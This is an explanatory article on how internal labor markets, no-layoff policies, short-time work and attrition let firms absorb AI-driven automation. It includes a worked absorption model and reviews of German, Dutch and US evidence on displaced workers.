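# Internal labor markets and no-layoff policies as buffers against AI automation

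## What are internal labor markets, no-layoff commitments and short-time work?

An employer that automates part of its work needs fewer hours of human labor for the same output. It can lay people off, move them to other jobs, shorten their hours, or let the staff shrink as people retire and quit. Many employers have used the alternatives to layoffs for decades, some out of custom and others because a contract, law or public subsidy required or encouraged them. Economists have studied these arrangements mainly in the context of recessions and industrial machinery. Employers now face the same choice in offices as they adopt AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

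In an internal labor market, a firm fills jobs from among its own employees and sets their pay and promotion by its own rules. A no-layoff commitment is a promise, by custom, company policy or contract, not to dismiss workers for economic reasons, for a set time or indefinitely. Short-time work is a public scheme that replaces part of the pay workers lose when their employer cuts hours instead of jobs. Germany's version, Kurzarbeit, is the best known.

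### How an internal labor market works

*Internal Labor Markets and Manpower Analysis* (Doeringer and Piore, 1971) gives the standard account of an internal labor market. It is a unit, such as a manufacturing plant, in which administrative rules rather than supply and demand decide what people earn and who does which job. Such a firm hires from outside into only a few jobs, called "ports of entry", usually at the bottom of a ladder, and fills higher jobs by promotion or transfer. Pay depends on the job rather than the person, so employees earn more mainly by moving up a grade. For example, an insurer might recruit trainees as claims assistants and later choose its adjusters, team leaders and branch managers from among them, whereas a building contractor that hires carpenters for each project at the going rate is using the external market.

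The outside market still matters at the ports of entry, where the firm competes for recruits. The encyclopedia entry *labour-market segmentation* describes the jobs further up as shielded from direct competition. A qualified outsider who would do the adjuster's work for less has no chance to offer. This protection helps people already inside the firm and hurts entrants, meaning people who seek a first job or a new employer.

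Doeringer and Piore argue that firms accept these constraints mainly because of custom, which hardens into rules that workers expect management to respect, and because of skills that are useful in only one workplace, which people learn on the job from colleagues. Suppose that, because of such skills, an experienced claims handler is worth $40 an hour to her insurer and $32 to any other employer, and she earns $36. If she quits or is dismissed, she and the insurer each lose $4 an hour, so both have a reason to stay together.

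Screening is another reason firms promote from within. A firm that has employed someone for five years knows far more about her than an interview could reveal, and promoting her costs less than searching outside. Loyalty also matters. People work harder for a promotion when they expect to stay long enough to receive it, and they teach juniors more willingly when the juniors cannot take their jobs.

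Automation weakens the financial case for keeping a worker but does not always eliminate it. If software takes over most claims handling, a handler may be worth only $30 an hour in her old job, less than her pay. But some of what she knows about the insurer's policies, customers and staff may still be useful in another job there, such as fraud investigation. If she is worth $38 in that job, both she and the insurer do better if she moves at her old wage than if she is laid off. If she is worth $34, the insurer gains from moving her only if her wage drops, perhaps to $33, which is still more than the $32 she could earn elsewhere. If AI agents can get the same knowledge from the company's files, the insurer has less reason to keep her.

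### Five ways to use less labor

A firm that needs less labor than before has five options, and most firms combine them.

- Shorter hours: the firm cuts overtime or the working week, and everyone keeps a job.
- Moves between jobs, or redeployment: a worker whose job has shrunk or gone takes another job with the same employer or corporate group.
- Attrition: staff numbers fall because the firm does not replace people who quit, retire or die.
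- Fewer hires: the firm creates fewer new posts than it would have done without the machines. Its headcount may stay level or even grow.
- Layoffs.

Redeployment depends on the firm's need to hire. Moving the claims handler to fraud investigation saves the firm labor only if it would otherwise have hired an investigator, so each successful move fills a vacancy that an entrant might have taken. A firm's absorption capacity, the number of posts it can remove in a year without laying anyone off, therefore depends heavily on how many people leave and how fast the firm is growing.

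Custom, company policy, union contracts, public subsidy and dismissal law push firms toward different options on this list. By custom, large Japanese employers treat layoffs as a last resort, and those that break the custom mostly damage their reputation. Management can drop a company policy whenever it wants. A job-security clause, which is a term in a union or works-council agreement, is more binding. It limits layoffs or requires steps before them, such as an offer of retraining or a transfer. A workplace's employees elect its works council, which has the legal right to be informed and consulted and, on some matters, to give or withhold consent. Employment protection means legal rules that make dismissal slower, more expensive or subject to conditions. In Germany and France, for example, an employer must look for another suitable post before dismissing someone for economic reasons.

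| Arrangement | Encourages | Blocks or discourages | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custom of long-term employment | Moves within the firm or group, less overtime, attrition, fewer hires | Layoffs, through reputation | Employers drop the practice |
| Company no-layoff policy | Moves, attrition, fewer hires | Layoffs | Management changes its mind |
| Job-security clause | Moves, retraining, attrition | Layoffs of the workers it covers | The agreement expires |
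| Short-time work | Shorter hours | Layoffs, while the subsidy runs | The time limit |
| Employment protection | Attrition, negotiated departures, caution in hiring | Layoffs, through cost and delay | A change in the law |

All five arrangements in the table make layoffs harder or less attractive, but none stops a firm from leaving posts empty or hiring fewer people. A firm can therefore keep every promise and still employ far fewer people ten years later. Only a rarer kind of union clause, which sets a minimum number of staff, also prevents cuts through attrition.

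### A slump or a lost task

The best option depends on whether the work will come back. If a car plant runs out of a key component for three months, demand for its cars is intact and its workers' skills will be just as useful when the parts arrive. Dismissing people only to hire and train others would waste money. Shorter hours suit this case well, and governments designed short-time schemes for temporary problems like it.

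Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods maker, is an example of the other kind. In November 2026 it announced plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, as Blumenfeld (2026) notes in *Challenger Report*. It plans to do this through automation, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Because those tasks are not expected to return to people, cutting hours would only spread a permanent loss of work across more employees. The firm must instead find the workers other jobs, wait for them to leave, or lay them off. The 2030 deadline gives it several years to let workers leave on their own.

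Losing tasks does not always mean losing jobs. In their research review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain that automation also lowers costs and prices, and that if customers respond by buying much more, the firm may need as many workers as before for the remaining tasks. Otherwise, work shifts away from people. When work dries up, managers can find it hard to tell a slump from a lost task, because the two can look the same at first and often arrive together.

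### AI use and AI-attributed job cuts in late 2026

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks US employers whether they have used AI in any business function. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the average over six surveys had reached 40.7%, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). These figures count AI of every kind. The evidence on agents comes from companies' own surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. In a survey by Genpact,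 which sells AI services, 79% reported agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly and consistently across functions, according to *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (EconoTimes, 2026). One agent in one department is enough to count as "in production", so the lower figures are a better guide to how much work agents do.

The usual source on job cuts is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts employers announce, along with the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 and attributed 20,992 of them, or 28%, to AI. Over the first eleven months of the year, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total. That was 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to 中财网, even though Blumenfeld reports that total announced cuts fell by 41%. The AI count varies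 widely from month to month. November's was more than 16 times October's, which implies that AI accounted for under 3% of October's cuts. The firm's Andy Challenger also said that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI, as Inland News Today reported in *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

These are employers' explanations, and an employer might rather tell investors about AI than about weak sales. By contrast, in Gallup data that Revell (2026) describes in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, only 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the reason. But many of them named restructuring or the elimination of their role, and they may never learn whether software was behind it. The true figure is probably between the two, but we can't tell where from these sources.

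### Using AI and changing headcount

Far more firms use AI than report any change in staff because of it. In a survey supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, the US Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Of those businesses, 2.3% said it had raised employment, 2.0% said it had lowered it, and 95.7% reported no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment over the past three years. The same executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

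In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. About half that share reported in 2026 that this had happened, according to Tinkoff and colleagues. Even so, 39% now expect a decline in the coming year.

Averages across firms can hide the effects of heavier AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that two thirds of the firms that use AI use it only to help people with their tasks. Those firms would probably not cut staff. It also finds that firms that use AI in more business functions and invest more in it are more likely to report falling employment. Agents are mostly part of this heavier use, so the lack of disruption in the early 2026 figures is weak evidence about what will happen once agents are common.

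The same working paper puts AI use at 18% of firms when it counts every firm equally, but at 32% when it weights firms by employment. The heaviest users are therefore often firms large enough to have an internal labor market, with other departments to move people into.

Even when headcount is steady, AI can also affect workers in ways that layoff counts don't measure. A 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey found that more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers in the bank's region used AI (Liberty Street Economics, *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*, 2026). Layoffs were uncommon, and retraining was the main way firms adjusted, according to the summary that Human Progress reprinted in *regional businesses are adopting ai without widespread layoffs*. Some firms had hired less because of AI, while others had added people to help them use it.

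### Slowing adoption and softening its effects

People who argue for or against these arrangements often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether a firm with an arrangement such as a no-layoff commitment or strict dismissal rules installs AI agents later, or in fewer jobs, than it otherwise would. The second is whether the arrangement helps workers keep their jobs, pay and hours once the agents are in place.

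These policies can affect the pace of automation and the harm to workers differently. A firm might promise no layoffs, bring in AI agents at once and shrink its workforce through retirements, which would soften the effect on workers without slowing adoption. Strict dismissal law might delay the savings from an AI system so long that a firm does not buy it. The firm might then lose customers to a competitor that did, and its workers would lose their jobs anyway. A promise of job security could even speed up adoption if workers who feel safe are more willing to show engineers how their work is really done. The effect may also differ between existing employees and people hoping to join the firm, because a firm that never lays anyone off may have no openings.

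## How much automation can a firm absorb without laying anyone off?

A firm that promises no layoffs can eliminate jobs only as fast as workers leave or move to other roles in the firm. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of that rate.

### The no-layoff condition

Suppose that AI agents take over work in one group of jobs, such as claims handling at an insurer, and leave the rest of the firm alone. Five quantities matter:

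- *s* is the affected group's share of the firm's staff.
- *a* is the share of the group's posts that the firm removes in a year.
- *q* is the share of employees who leave in a year by quitting, retiring or dying. For simplicity it is the same throughout the firm.
- *g* is the yearly growth of posts in the rest of the firm.
- *m* is the share of openings in the rest of the firm that displaced workers can fill.

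As a fraction of total staff, the firm removes *a* × *s* posts a year. Over the same year *q* × *s* people leave the group anyway, and their posts can go without a layoff. The rest of the firm makes up 1 − *s* of the staff and has (*q* + *g*) × (1 − *s*) openings, some from departures and some from growth. Displaced workers can fill a fraction *m* of these. The firm avoids layoffs if

*a* × *s* ≤ *q* × *s* + *m* × (*q* + *g*) × (1 − *s*)

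The first term on the right is attrition and the second is redeployment. Dividing both sides by *s* gives the fastest pace at which the firm can shrink the group: *q* + *m* × (*q* + *g*) × (1 − *s*) / *s*. When the group is small, there are many vacancies elsewhere for each displaced worker. As the group approaches the whole firm, the redeployment term falls to zero, and the firm can remove posts only as fast as people leave.

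The faster the rest of the firm grows, the more automation the firm can absorb without layoffs. If the rest of the firm cuts posts as fast as people leave it, *g* equals −*q* and there are no openings to move into.

The hardest number to estimate is *m*. It depends on whether a claims handler has the skills for the vacancy or can learn them, whether she can commute to it, whether she will accept the pay, and whether the hiring manager will take her over an outside candidate.

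### An illustrative firm

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm has 10,000 staff, of whom 2,000 work in the affected group (*s* = 0.2). Each year 8% of employees leave (*q* = 0.08), the rest of the firm is not growing (*g* = 0), and displaced workers can fill a quarter of the openings there (*m* = 0.25). The group loses 160 people a year through attrition. Attrition among the other 8,000 employees creates 640 openings a year, and displaced workers fill 160 of them. The firm can therefore cut 320 posts a year without layoffs, and removing 1,000 takes about 3.1 years.

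| Case | Attrition in the group | Moves to other jobs | Posts absorbed a year | Years to remove half the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 160 | 160 | 320 | 3.1 |
| Half as many people leave (*q* = 0.04) | 80 | 80 | 160 | 6.3 |
| Rest of the firm grows 3% a year (*g* = 0.03) | 160 | 220 | 380 | 2.6 |
| Displaced workers fit half the openings (*m* = 0.5) | 160 | 320 | 480 | 2.1 |
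| Group is 60% of staff (*s* = 0.6) | 480 | 80 | 560 | 5.4 |

Halving the rate at which people leave doubles the time, because it halves both terms. In the last row the firm absorbs more posts than in the base case, but half the group is now 3,000 posts. Moves to other jobs cover only 80 of them a year, because there are fewer jobs outside the group.

Holding staff numbers constant makes the answers too optimistic, because fewer people are left to quit as the group shrinks. If 8% of the remaining members leave each year, removing the 1,000 posts takes about 3.6 years instead of 3.1, and removing the 3,000 takes about 7.0 instead of 5.4.

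The agents may be ready long before enough staff have left. If the base-case firm installs them all on the first day, it starts with 1,000 surplus workers and has none after 3.1 years, an average of about 500 over that period. It pays roughly 1,560 worker-years of wages for work the agents already do, or about one and a half times the annual wages it will eventually save. A firm that keeps its no-layoff promise therefore has a reason to install agents in stages.

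Shorter hours can absorb some of the automation. If the firm cuts the group's working week from 40 hours to 38, it uses 5% less labor, equivalent to 100 of the 2,000 posts. That leaves 900 posts to absorb, which takes 2.8 years. Unlike departures, which recur every year, this reduction happens only once unless the firm cuts hours again. Each cut also lowers workers' pay unless the employer or a public scheme makes up the difference.

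### How many people leave in a year

Americans change jobs so often that attrition can seem almost unlimited. They quit 38.0 million jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Employers laid off or discharged people 21.2 million times. Another 3.5 million departures were retirements, deaths, disabilities and transfers to other sites of the same firm. About 2.0% of employees quit in an average month, or roughly 24% a year, compared with only about 2% a year who left through retirement or the other causes in that last group.

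Few firms automating office work can count on an annual quit rate close to the 24% average. Restaurants and hotels raise that average. Their monthly quit rate was 4.2% in 2025, against 1.3% in finance and insurance, 1.4% in manufacturing and 0.8% in government, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average quits rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted*. Quit rates also overstate the number of posts that departures free up, because three people can quit the same post in one year but the firm can remove it only once.

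In January 2026, 0.7% of employees quit at private establishments with 5,000 or more staff, compared with 2.2% across the private sector, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That suggests about 8% a year at the largest workplaces, though this is a rough estimate based on one winter month, and the January 2025 figure was 0.9%. Large employers are also the most likely to have promotion ladders and secure jobs, which give people reasons to stay. So a firm that offers more security probably has less attrition to rely on when it needs to shrink.

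In Japan, departures in 2025 came to 13.7% of employees, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's annual survey of workplaces with five or more regular employees (*令和７（2025）年雇用動向調査結果の概況*, 2026). The rate was 11.4% for full-time workers and 19.9% for part-timers. In finance and insurance it was 6.6%.

The survey's statistical appendix, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *付属統計表*, breaks down departures by reason. Over the year, 10.2% of employees left for personal reasons, 0.6% because of mandatory retirement, and 0.3% because of death or illness, for a total attrition rate of 11.1%. Another 1.7% left when a fixed-term contract ended, and an employer can also reduce its workforce by not renewing such contracts. Only 0.4% left because of the employer's business circumstances.

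Applied to the base-case firm, with everything but *q* unchanged, these rates give very different waits.

| Rate of leaving taken from | Yearly rate | Posts absorbed a year | Years to remove 1,000 posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, all employers (quits) | 24% | 960 | 1.0 |
| US, finance and insurance (quits) | 15.6% | 624 | 1.6 |
| US, private workplaces with 5,000 or more staff (quits, January 2026) | 8.4% | 336 | 3.0 |
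| Japan, all employees (personal reasons, retirement, death or illness) | 11.1% | 444 | 2.3 |
| Japan, finance and insurance (all departures) | 6.6% | 264 | 3.8 |

The US rows are monthly rates multiplied by twelve and exclude retirements. The last row includes people who left at the employer's initiative, so it is too high as a measure of attrition.

### How shrinking employers divide cuts between quits and layoffs

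Employers sometimes lay people off instead of waiting for them to leave. *Labor market flows in the cross section and over time* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2011) studies US workplaces between 2001 and 2010. It begins with a simple model in which a constant share of staff quits. An employer that shrinks more slowly than its staff quit needs no layoffs, and each post lost beyond that point means one layoff. This threshold is the no-layoff condition without the redeployment term.

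They then compared the model with more than 277,000 quarterly records from the government survey that also supplies the US figures above. Quits outnumbered layoffs at workplaces that shrank by less than 20% in a quarter. Layoffs outnumbered quits at those that shrank faster, because the quit rate peaked at about 20% of staff per quarter. Unlike in the model, even shrinking workplaces kept hiring, so some workers who quit were replaced, and some workplaces laid people off when attrition alone could have covered the reduction.

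The faster a workplace shrank, the higher its quit rate. Davis and colleagues link this to an "abandon-ship" effect, in which workers leave struggling employers that cannot match the pay offered elsewhere. A profitable insurer that automates its claims department may not get that extra attrition, since it can still pay well. The study covers workforce reductions of every kind from years before AI agents existed, so its quit rates may be too high for firms that shrink because of automation.

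Attrition can absorb little of a sudden cut. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2005) found in *The Flow Approach to Labor Markets* that, of the jobs lost at shrinking and closing US workplaces, more than two thirds were at workplaces that shrank by over 10% within a quarter, and more than a fifth were at workplaces that closed. In the illustrative firm, a 10% cut in one quarter would remove 1,000 posts, but the firm can absorb only about 80 in that time.

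A gradual reduction is much easier to manage. Procter & Gamble's planned cut to its product-supply workforce, for example, is roughly 5% to 8% a year. Ordinary departures could cover much of a cut at that pace if people leave the jobs the company wants to remove.

Earlier research that Davis and colleagues cite found that French workplaces, by contrast, adjusted mainly by changing how many people they hired, even when they were shrinking. Davis and colleagues suggest that employers in the two countries may adjust staff differently, but do not settle why. Stricter French dismissal rules would be one explanation.

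### When many firms automate at once

*q*, *g* and *m* tend to fall together when many firms automate at the same time, although the condition treats them as separate facts about one firm. People quit mostly because they have found, or expect to find, something better. If other employers are also replacing work with agents and leaving posts unfilled, fewer people will risk quitting. Some firms may also get fewer orders and so grow more slowly. And if agents can do claims handling, they can probably do some of the invoicing and customer-service work that a claims handler might have moved into, so *m* falls and *s* rises.

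The evidence on quits is good, although it comes from recessions. Davis and colleagues found that the quarterly quit rate in 2008–2009 was several percentage points lower than in better years at workplaces growing or shrinking at the same pace. The gap was widest at those shrinking quickly. Quits fell steeply in that recession, even though they would have risen if they had depended only on how fast each workplace was shrinking, since more workplaces were shrinking. Attrition was therefore weakest when employers most needed it. Household survey data in *quits layoffs and labor supply* also show quits and layoffs moving in opposite directions among people who left a job without going straight to another.

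Quits can fall without a recession. The US monthly quit rate fell from 2.8% in 2022 to 2.0% in 2025, a decline of 29%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the illustrative firm's annual leaving rate falls by the same proportion, from 8% to 5.7%, the firm absorbs about 229 posts a year instead of 320, and removing 1,000 takes 4.4 years. If agents also take over many of the jobs to which people could have moved, so that *m* falls from 0.25 to 0.10, the firm absorbs 160 posts a year and needs 6.3 years. A firm with no suitable openings can rely only on attrition.

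This also suggests that automation mostly hurts people looking for work, who find fewer openings, until it exceeds firms' absorption capacity and employees start to lose their jobs. Recessions have followed a similar pattern. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2006) found that changes in how quickly people find work explain most of the movement in unemployment in mild downturns, while job losses matter more in severe ones.

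The US job openings rate reached 4.6% in October 2026, its highest since May 2024, according to Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both fields with much work that AI could do. That would be good for redeployment if it lasted, but openings in finance swing widely, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 129,000 in December 2025 and 313,000 a month later. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4% and the quit rate slipped to 2.1%, so the extra openings had not yet led to more moves between employers.

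### Limited retraining capacity in a whole economy

A firm's capacity to absorb automation without layoffs is a poor guide to how much a country can absorb. Most of a firm's attrition is people leaving for other jobs. They reduce the number of workers the firm must place, but they still need work. Only people who retire, die or otherwise stop working reduce the number who need jobs, so firms cannot all shrink by losing workers to each other.

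In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models this problem for an economy rather than a firm. He assumes that AI eventually automates 35% of labor tasks and that 10% of that change has already happened. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. The speed of adoption changes the timing of displacement but not the total.

Displaced workers join a queue for retraining and new work. With no queue, the average worker would need about nine and a half months to retrain and find work. But a shortage of instructors, training places and counselors limits how many people can do so each year. As the queue grows, each worker waits longer, and more successful retrainees enter the same jobs at once, which pushes down wages there. Longer waits and lower wages discourage workers from continuing, and some leave the labor force for good, for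 example through early retirement or disability insurance.

In the slower of Levy Yeyati's two main scenarios, the economy takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption. Displacement peaks at 2.625% of the workforce a year, equal to the retraining capacity he sets for the economy. In the faster scenario, the transition takes 4.4 years and displacement peaks at 8.75% of the workforce a year, more than three times the retraining capacity. The share of displaced workers who leave the labor force rises from 8% to 26%.

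Only the second of those percentages is a prediction. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings so that the slow scenario would match a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers, in which about 8% had left the labor force. The rate was 4% among those aged 20 to 34 and 18% among those aged 55 to 67.

Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner, so he calculates how large those gains must be to make up for the harm. For the faster path to break even on his measure of welfare, which gives some value to time outside work, full adoption would have to raise labor productivity by a further 7.2%. To break even on market output alone, the gain would have to be 12.0%. He compares these thresholds with two scenarios based on OECD estimates, with gains of about 4% and 9%. At his reference capacity, the larger gain is enough to break even on welfare but not on output, and the smaller gain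 is not enough for either.

In the model, displacing one more worker also lengthens the queue for everyone else, and employers don't bear that loss. At the peak of the slow transition, the combined loss to those other people equals 1.29 years of average earnings. The same displacement five years later would cost them 0.46 years. An employer that spreads its cuts over several years could therefore help people it has never employed.

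It is harder to say how much firms could help in practice, because Levy Yeyati does not model their staffing decisions or internal labor markets. He defines retraining capacity to include every route back into work, so moves inside firms would count toward it. But he has no direct measure of this capacity, and his results depend heavily on it. With half as much capacity, 24.4% of displaced workers leave the labor force even on the slow path, and 45.3% do on the fast one. If AI eventually automates 25% of tasks instead of 35%, the productivity gain that the fast path needs to break even on welfare drops from 7.2% to 3.8%.

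## Do workers whose tasks are automated keep a job at the same firm?

In the illustrative firm, displaced workers could fill a quarter of the openings in other departments, but that figure was invented. Several studies of past automation followed individual workers for years and measured how often they moved to a new job with the same employer. German manufacturing workers who faced more robots were more likely to stay at their plant, usually in a different job. Dutch workers were more likely to leave an employer that automated, and few American telephone operators found other work at AT&T after it mechanized their switchboards. Research on AI inside firms is newer and mostly covers tools that assist people. So far it has found less hiring and no rise in departures.

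### German factory workers and robots

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used Germany's social-security records, which list each private-sector employee's workplace, occupation and pay. They wanted to compare 402 local labor markets that gained more or fewer robots between 1994 and 2014. But the International Federation of Robotics, which surveys robot suppliers every year, counts robots only by country and industry. Dauth and colleagues therefore predicted each region's exposure from the industries it had in 1994:

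exposure of region *r* = sum over all industries *j* of (share of *r*'s jobs in *j*) × (new robots in *j* across Germany ÷ workers in *j* in 1994)

If carmakers employed 10% of a region's workers and the car industry added 100 robots per thousand workers, cars alone would raise the region's exposure by 10 robots per thousand workers. The average region's exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers. An industry might buy robots because it is booming, so the study uses only the part of the increase that matched robot purchases by the same industries in seven other European countries.

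Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about two more jobs elsewhere in the region, mainly in services to other businesses, so total employment barely changed. The table breaks down the manufacturing jobs lost by 2014 from one more robot per thousand workers, in a region that had 100,000 manufacturing jobs in 1994.

| People working in the region's manufacturing sector in 2014 | Change |
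| --- | --- |
| At the same plant as in 1994 | +172 |
| In manufacturing in 1994, now at a different plant | −250 |
| Entered the labor market after 1994 | −247 |
| Worked in another sector in 1994 | −49 |
| Worked in another region in 1994 | −4 |
| Not employed in 1994 | −88 |
| Total | −466 |

People who already worked in manufacturing account for only 78 of the 466 lost jobs, because more of them stayed at their plants, even though fewer found work at other plants. People who entered the labor market after 1994 account for more than half of the lost jobs. Many of them started out in services, where jobs for entrants grew. The estimate for workers who stayed is more certain than the estimates for entrants and for the total, either of which could be due to chance under the study's stricter statistical test.

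About three quarters of the extra workers who stayed had a different occupation by 2014. Their new occupations paid better, employed more graduates and involved less routine work. Dauth and colleagues found no sign that these workers had gone back to university, so they probably learned the new work on the job or in shorter courses.

The study also follows 720,562 manufacturing workers who were 22 to 44 years old in 1994 and had been with their employer for at least two years. It compares a worker whose industry added 26 robots per thousand workers, more than three quarters of the sample faced, with a worker in the bottom quarter, whose industry added about 5.5. Over the next 20 years, the more exposed worker spent 171 more days at the original plant, with about 59% of those extra days in a different occupation. Between 1978 and 1994, workers in the industries that later bought robots had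 not stayed longer at their plants, so the difference probably doesn't just continue an older pattern in those industries.

The records identify plants rather than companies, so a worker who moves to another factory in the same corporate group counts as having left, and the study could miss this kind of redeployment. But moves to other manufacturing plants in the region fell overall, so such transfers can't have absorbed many workers there.

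### Did the workers who stayed earn less?

The study's two versions report different effects on pay. *German Robots*, the 2017 working paper by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, concluded that existing employees gained job stability at the cost of lower wages. In the published article, robots hardly changed average earnings, and workers who stayed at their plant earned more as they moved to new tasks. The working paper also attributed the whole decline in manufacturing jobs to fewer openings for young entrants, whereas the published table attributes a little over half of the decline to this cause.

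The published numbers are closer to the working paper than this summary suggests. Over 20 years, the more exposed worker earned more at the original plant than the less exposed one, by about 43% of a year's starting pay. But he also worked there 171 days longer, just under half a year. The extra earnings are roughly what the extra time would bring at his old pay, so they are not evidence of a higher wage. Counting all employers, he worked about 30 days more and earned €3,357 less (8.7% of a year's pay), and neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The new occupations ranked higher, but the ranking uses each occupation's typical pay in 1994, and someone who moves into a better-paid occupation at 45 may not earn its typical wage.

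Machine operators, whose work robots took over most directly, fared worse than average, losing about 41% of a year's pay over the 20 years. Processing and maintenance workers lost about half as much.

The study provides little evidence on older workers, for whom other studies find the worst outcomes. The individual sample includes no one older than 44 in 1994, and the regional table counts people still working 20 years later, when most of those over 45 in 1994 would have retired.

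### Were German employers willing to keep them?

Employers may have kept workers because they valued their skills or because dismissal was expensive. Dauth and colleagues tested this by dividing regions according to union membership in 1993, which they treat as a sign of how well local institutions protect existing employees. In the more unionized half, robots raised the number of workers who stayed by 257 per 100,000 manufacturing jobs, compared with 128 in the other half. Total manufacturing job losses were 256 in the more unionized regions and 754 in the others. Both pairs of estimates are imprecise, and the two groups of regions may differ in other ways. But workers stayed longer even where unions were weak, which suggests that employers had reasons to keep them besides custom and the cost of dismissal.

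Regional data mix plants that bought robots with competitors that did not. Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, avoided this problem by adding questions about robots to a large German survey of workplaces and following plants before and after they bought their first robot. Total employment at these plants did not fall. It rose among technicians, engineers and managers and held steady among workers doing routine manual tasks. The plants also hired more young workers, the opposite of the regional result. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jobs young people lost may have been at plants without robots in the same industries.

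Although employment numbers were stable, both hiring and departures rose sharply among low-skilled workers, and middle-aged and older workers became more likely to leave. A plant can therefore keep the same number of routine jobs even as the people in them change.

### Retraining and the limit at age 55

Robots mostly affect factories, whereas *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg, 2023) covers West German firms with at least ten workers in every sector except agriculture. Every three years from 1995 to 2010, a survey asked firms whether they had delegated decisions to lower levels, introduced teams with their own responsibilities, set up profit centers, or restructured or merged departments. Battisti and colleagues measured technological and organizational change by the number of yes answers, from zero to four, and matched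 the firms to the full work histories of everyone they had employed.

This is a loose measure, since a firm can merge two departments without buying any software. But investment in information technology had similar effects on the mix of ages and jobs in a firm, and the mix changed during the three years when the firm reorganized but not during the three years before.

Each additional change lowered the chance that someone in a routine job would still be in one three years later by about 0.22 percentage points, though that estimate is imprecise. It raised the chance of moving up into an abstract job, which involves more analysis and judgment, by 0.15 points. That is 15 extra moves per 10,000 routine workers, compared with an average of 293 over three years, though Battisti and colleagues call the effect large. Three quarters of the extra moves were within the same firm. The chance of having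 a job at all did not change. After six years, most of the extra upward moves were to other firms, and moves down into manual work had also become more common.

Firms that reorganized also trained more. On average they trained 17.6% of their staff, and each reorganization added 1.3 percentage points. The increase was 2.5 points for workers who had completed an apprenticeship, 3.0 for graduates and 0.8 for those with neither. Routine workers were more likely to move up in firms that trained many apprentices, which already had instructors and courses, and in firms that recognized a union. German unions also run further training, which is often heavily subsidized.

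None of this helped workers aged 55 and over. For routine workers aged 55 to 59, each change cut the chance of being employed three years later by 1.3 percentage points, almost nine times the size of the increase for routine workers overall. Most of those who stopped working never returned. The effect was just as large for university graduates and people in abstract jobs in the same age group. Only about 42% of routine workers in this age group were still working three years later, so early retirement was already common, and reorganization added to it. A firm can reduce staff through early retirement without laying anyone off, so a no-layoff commitment may do little for a 57-year-old whose employer nudges her to retire.

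### Dutch firms that automate

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, used a more direct measure of automation, the amount Dutch firms report spending on automation services from outside suppliers, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The data cover 35,567 firms in all private non-financial sectors between 2000 and 2016, with about 5 million workers a year. On average, firms' automation spending was equal to 0.44% of their other costs, but they tended to spend in bursts. The researchers defined a burst as a year in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, was at least three times its average in other years. They found bursts at 10,422 firms (29%) and used the timing to estimate what happened to people who had worked there for at least three years.

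*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, by Bessen and colleagues, finds that workers at automating firms became more likely to leave. Over five years, they lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings, according to the published 2025 article (the 2020 draft estimated 10%). The loss came from days without work, not from lower daily pay, and unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of it. Older workers were more likely to retire early. The 2025 article also finds that losses were larger at smaller firms and among older and middle-educated workers.

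A loss of 9% over five years is less than 2% of pay a year, but it is an average over everyone at the firm, including people whose work did not change. In *Automatic Reaction*, an early version of the study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues compared their results with research on mass layoffs and found that automation displaces far fewer people, and more gradually. In *Firm-Level Automation*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found that automating firms grew faster than others, although their job growth slowed markedly around the burst of spending on automation.

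Spending on computers had no such effect on workers. This difference matters for AI because AI software includes both assistants that help office workers write and agents that answer customers. The agents probably more closely resemble the automated customer service in the Dutch data, because they do the work without the employee.

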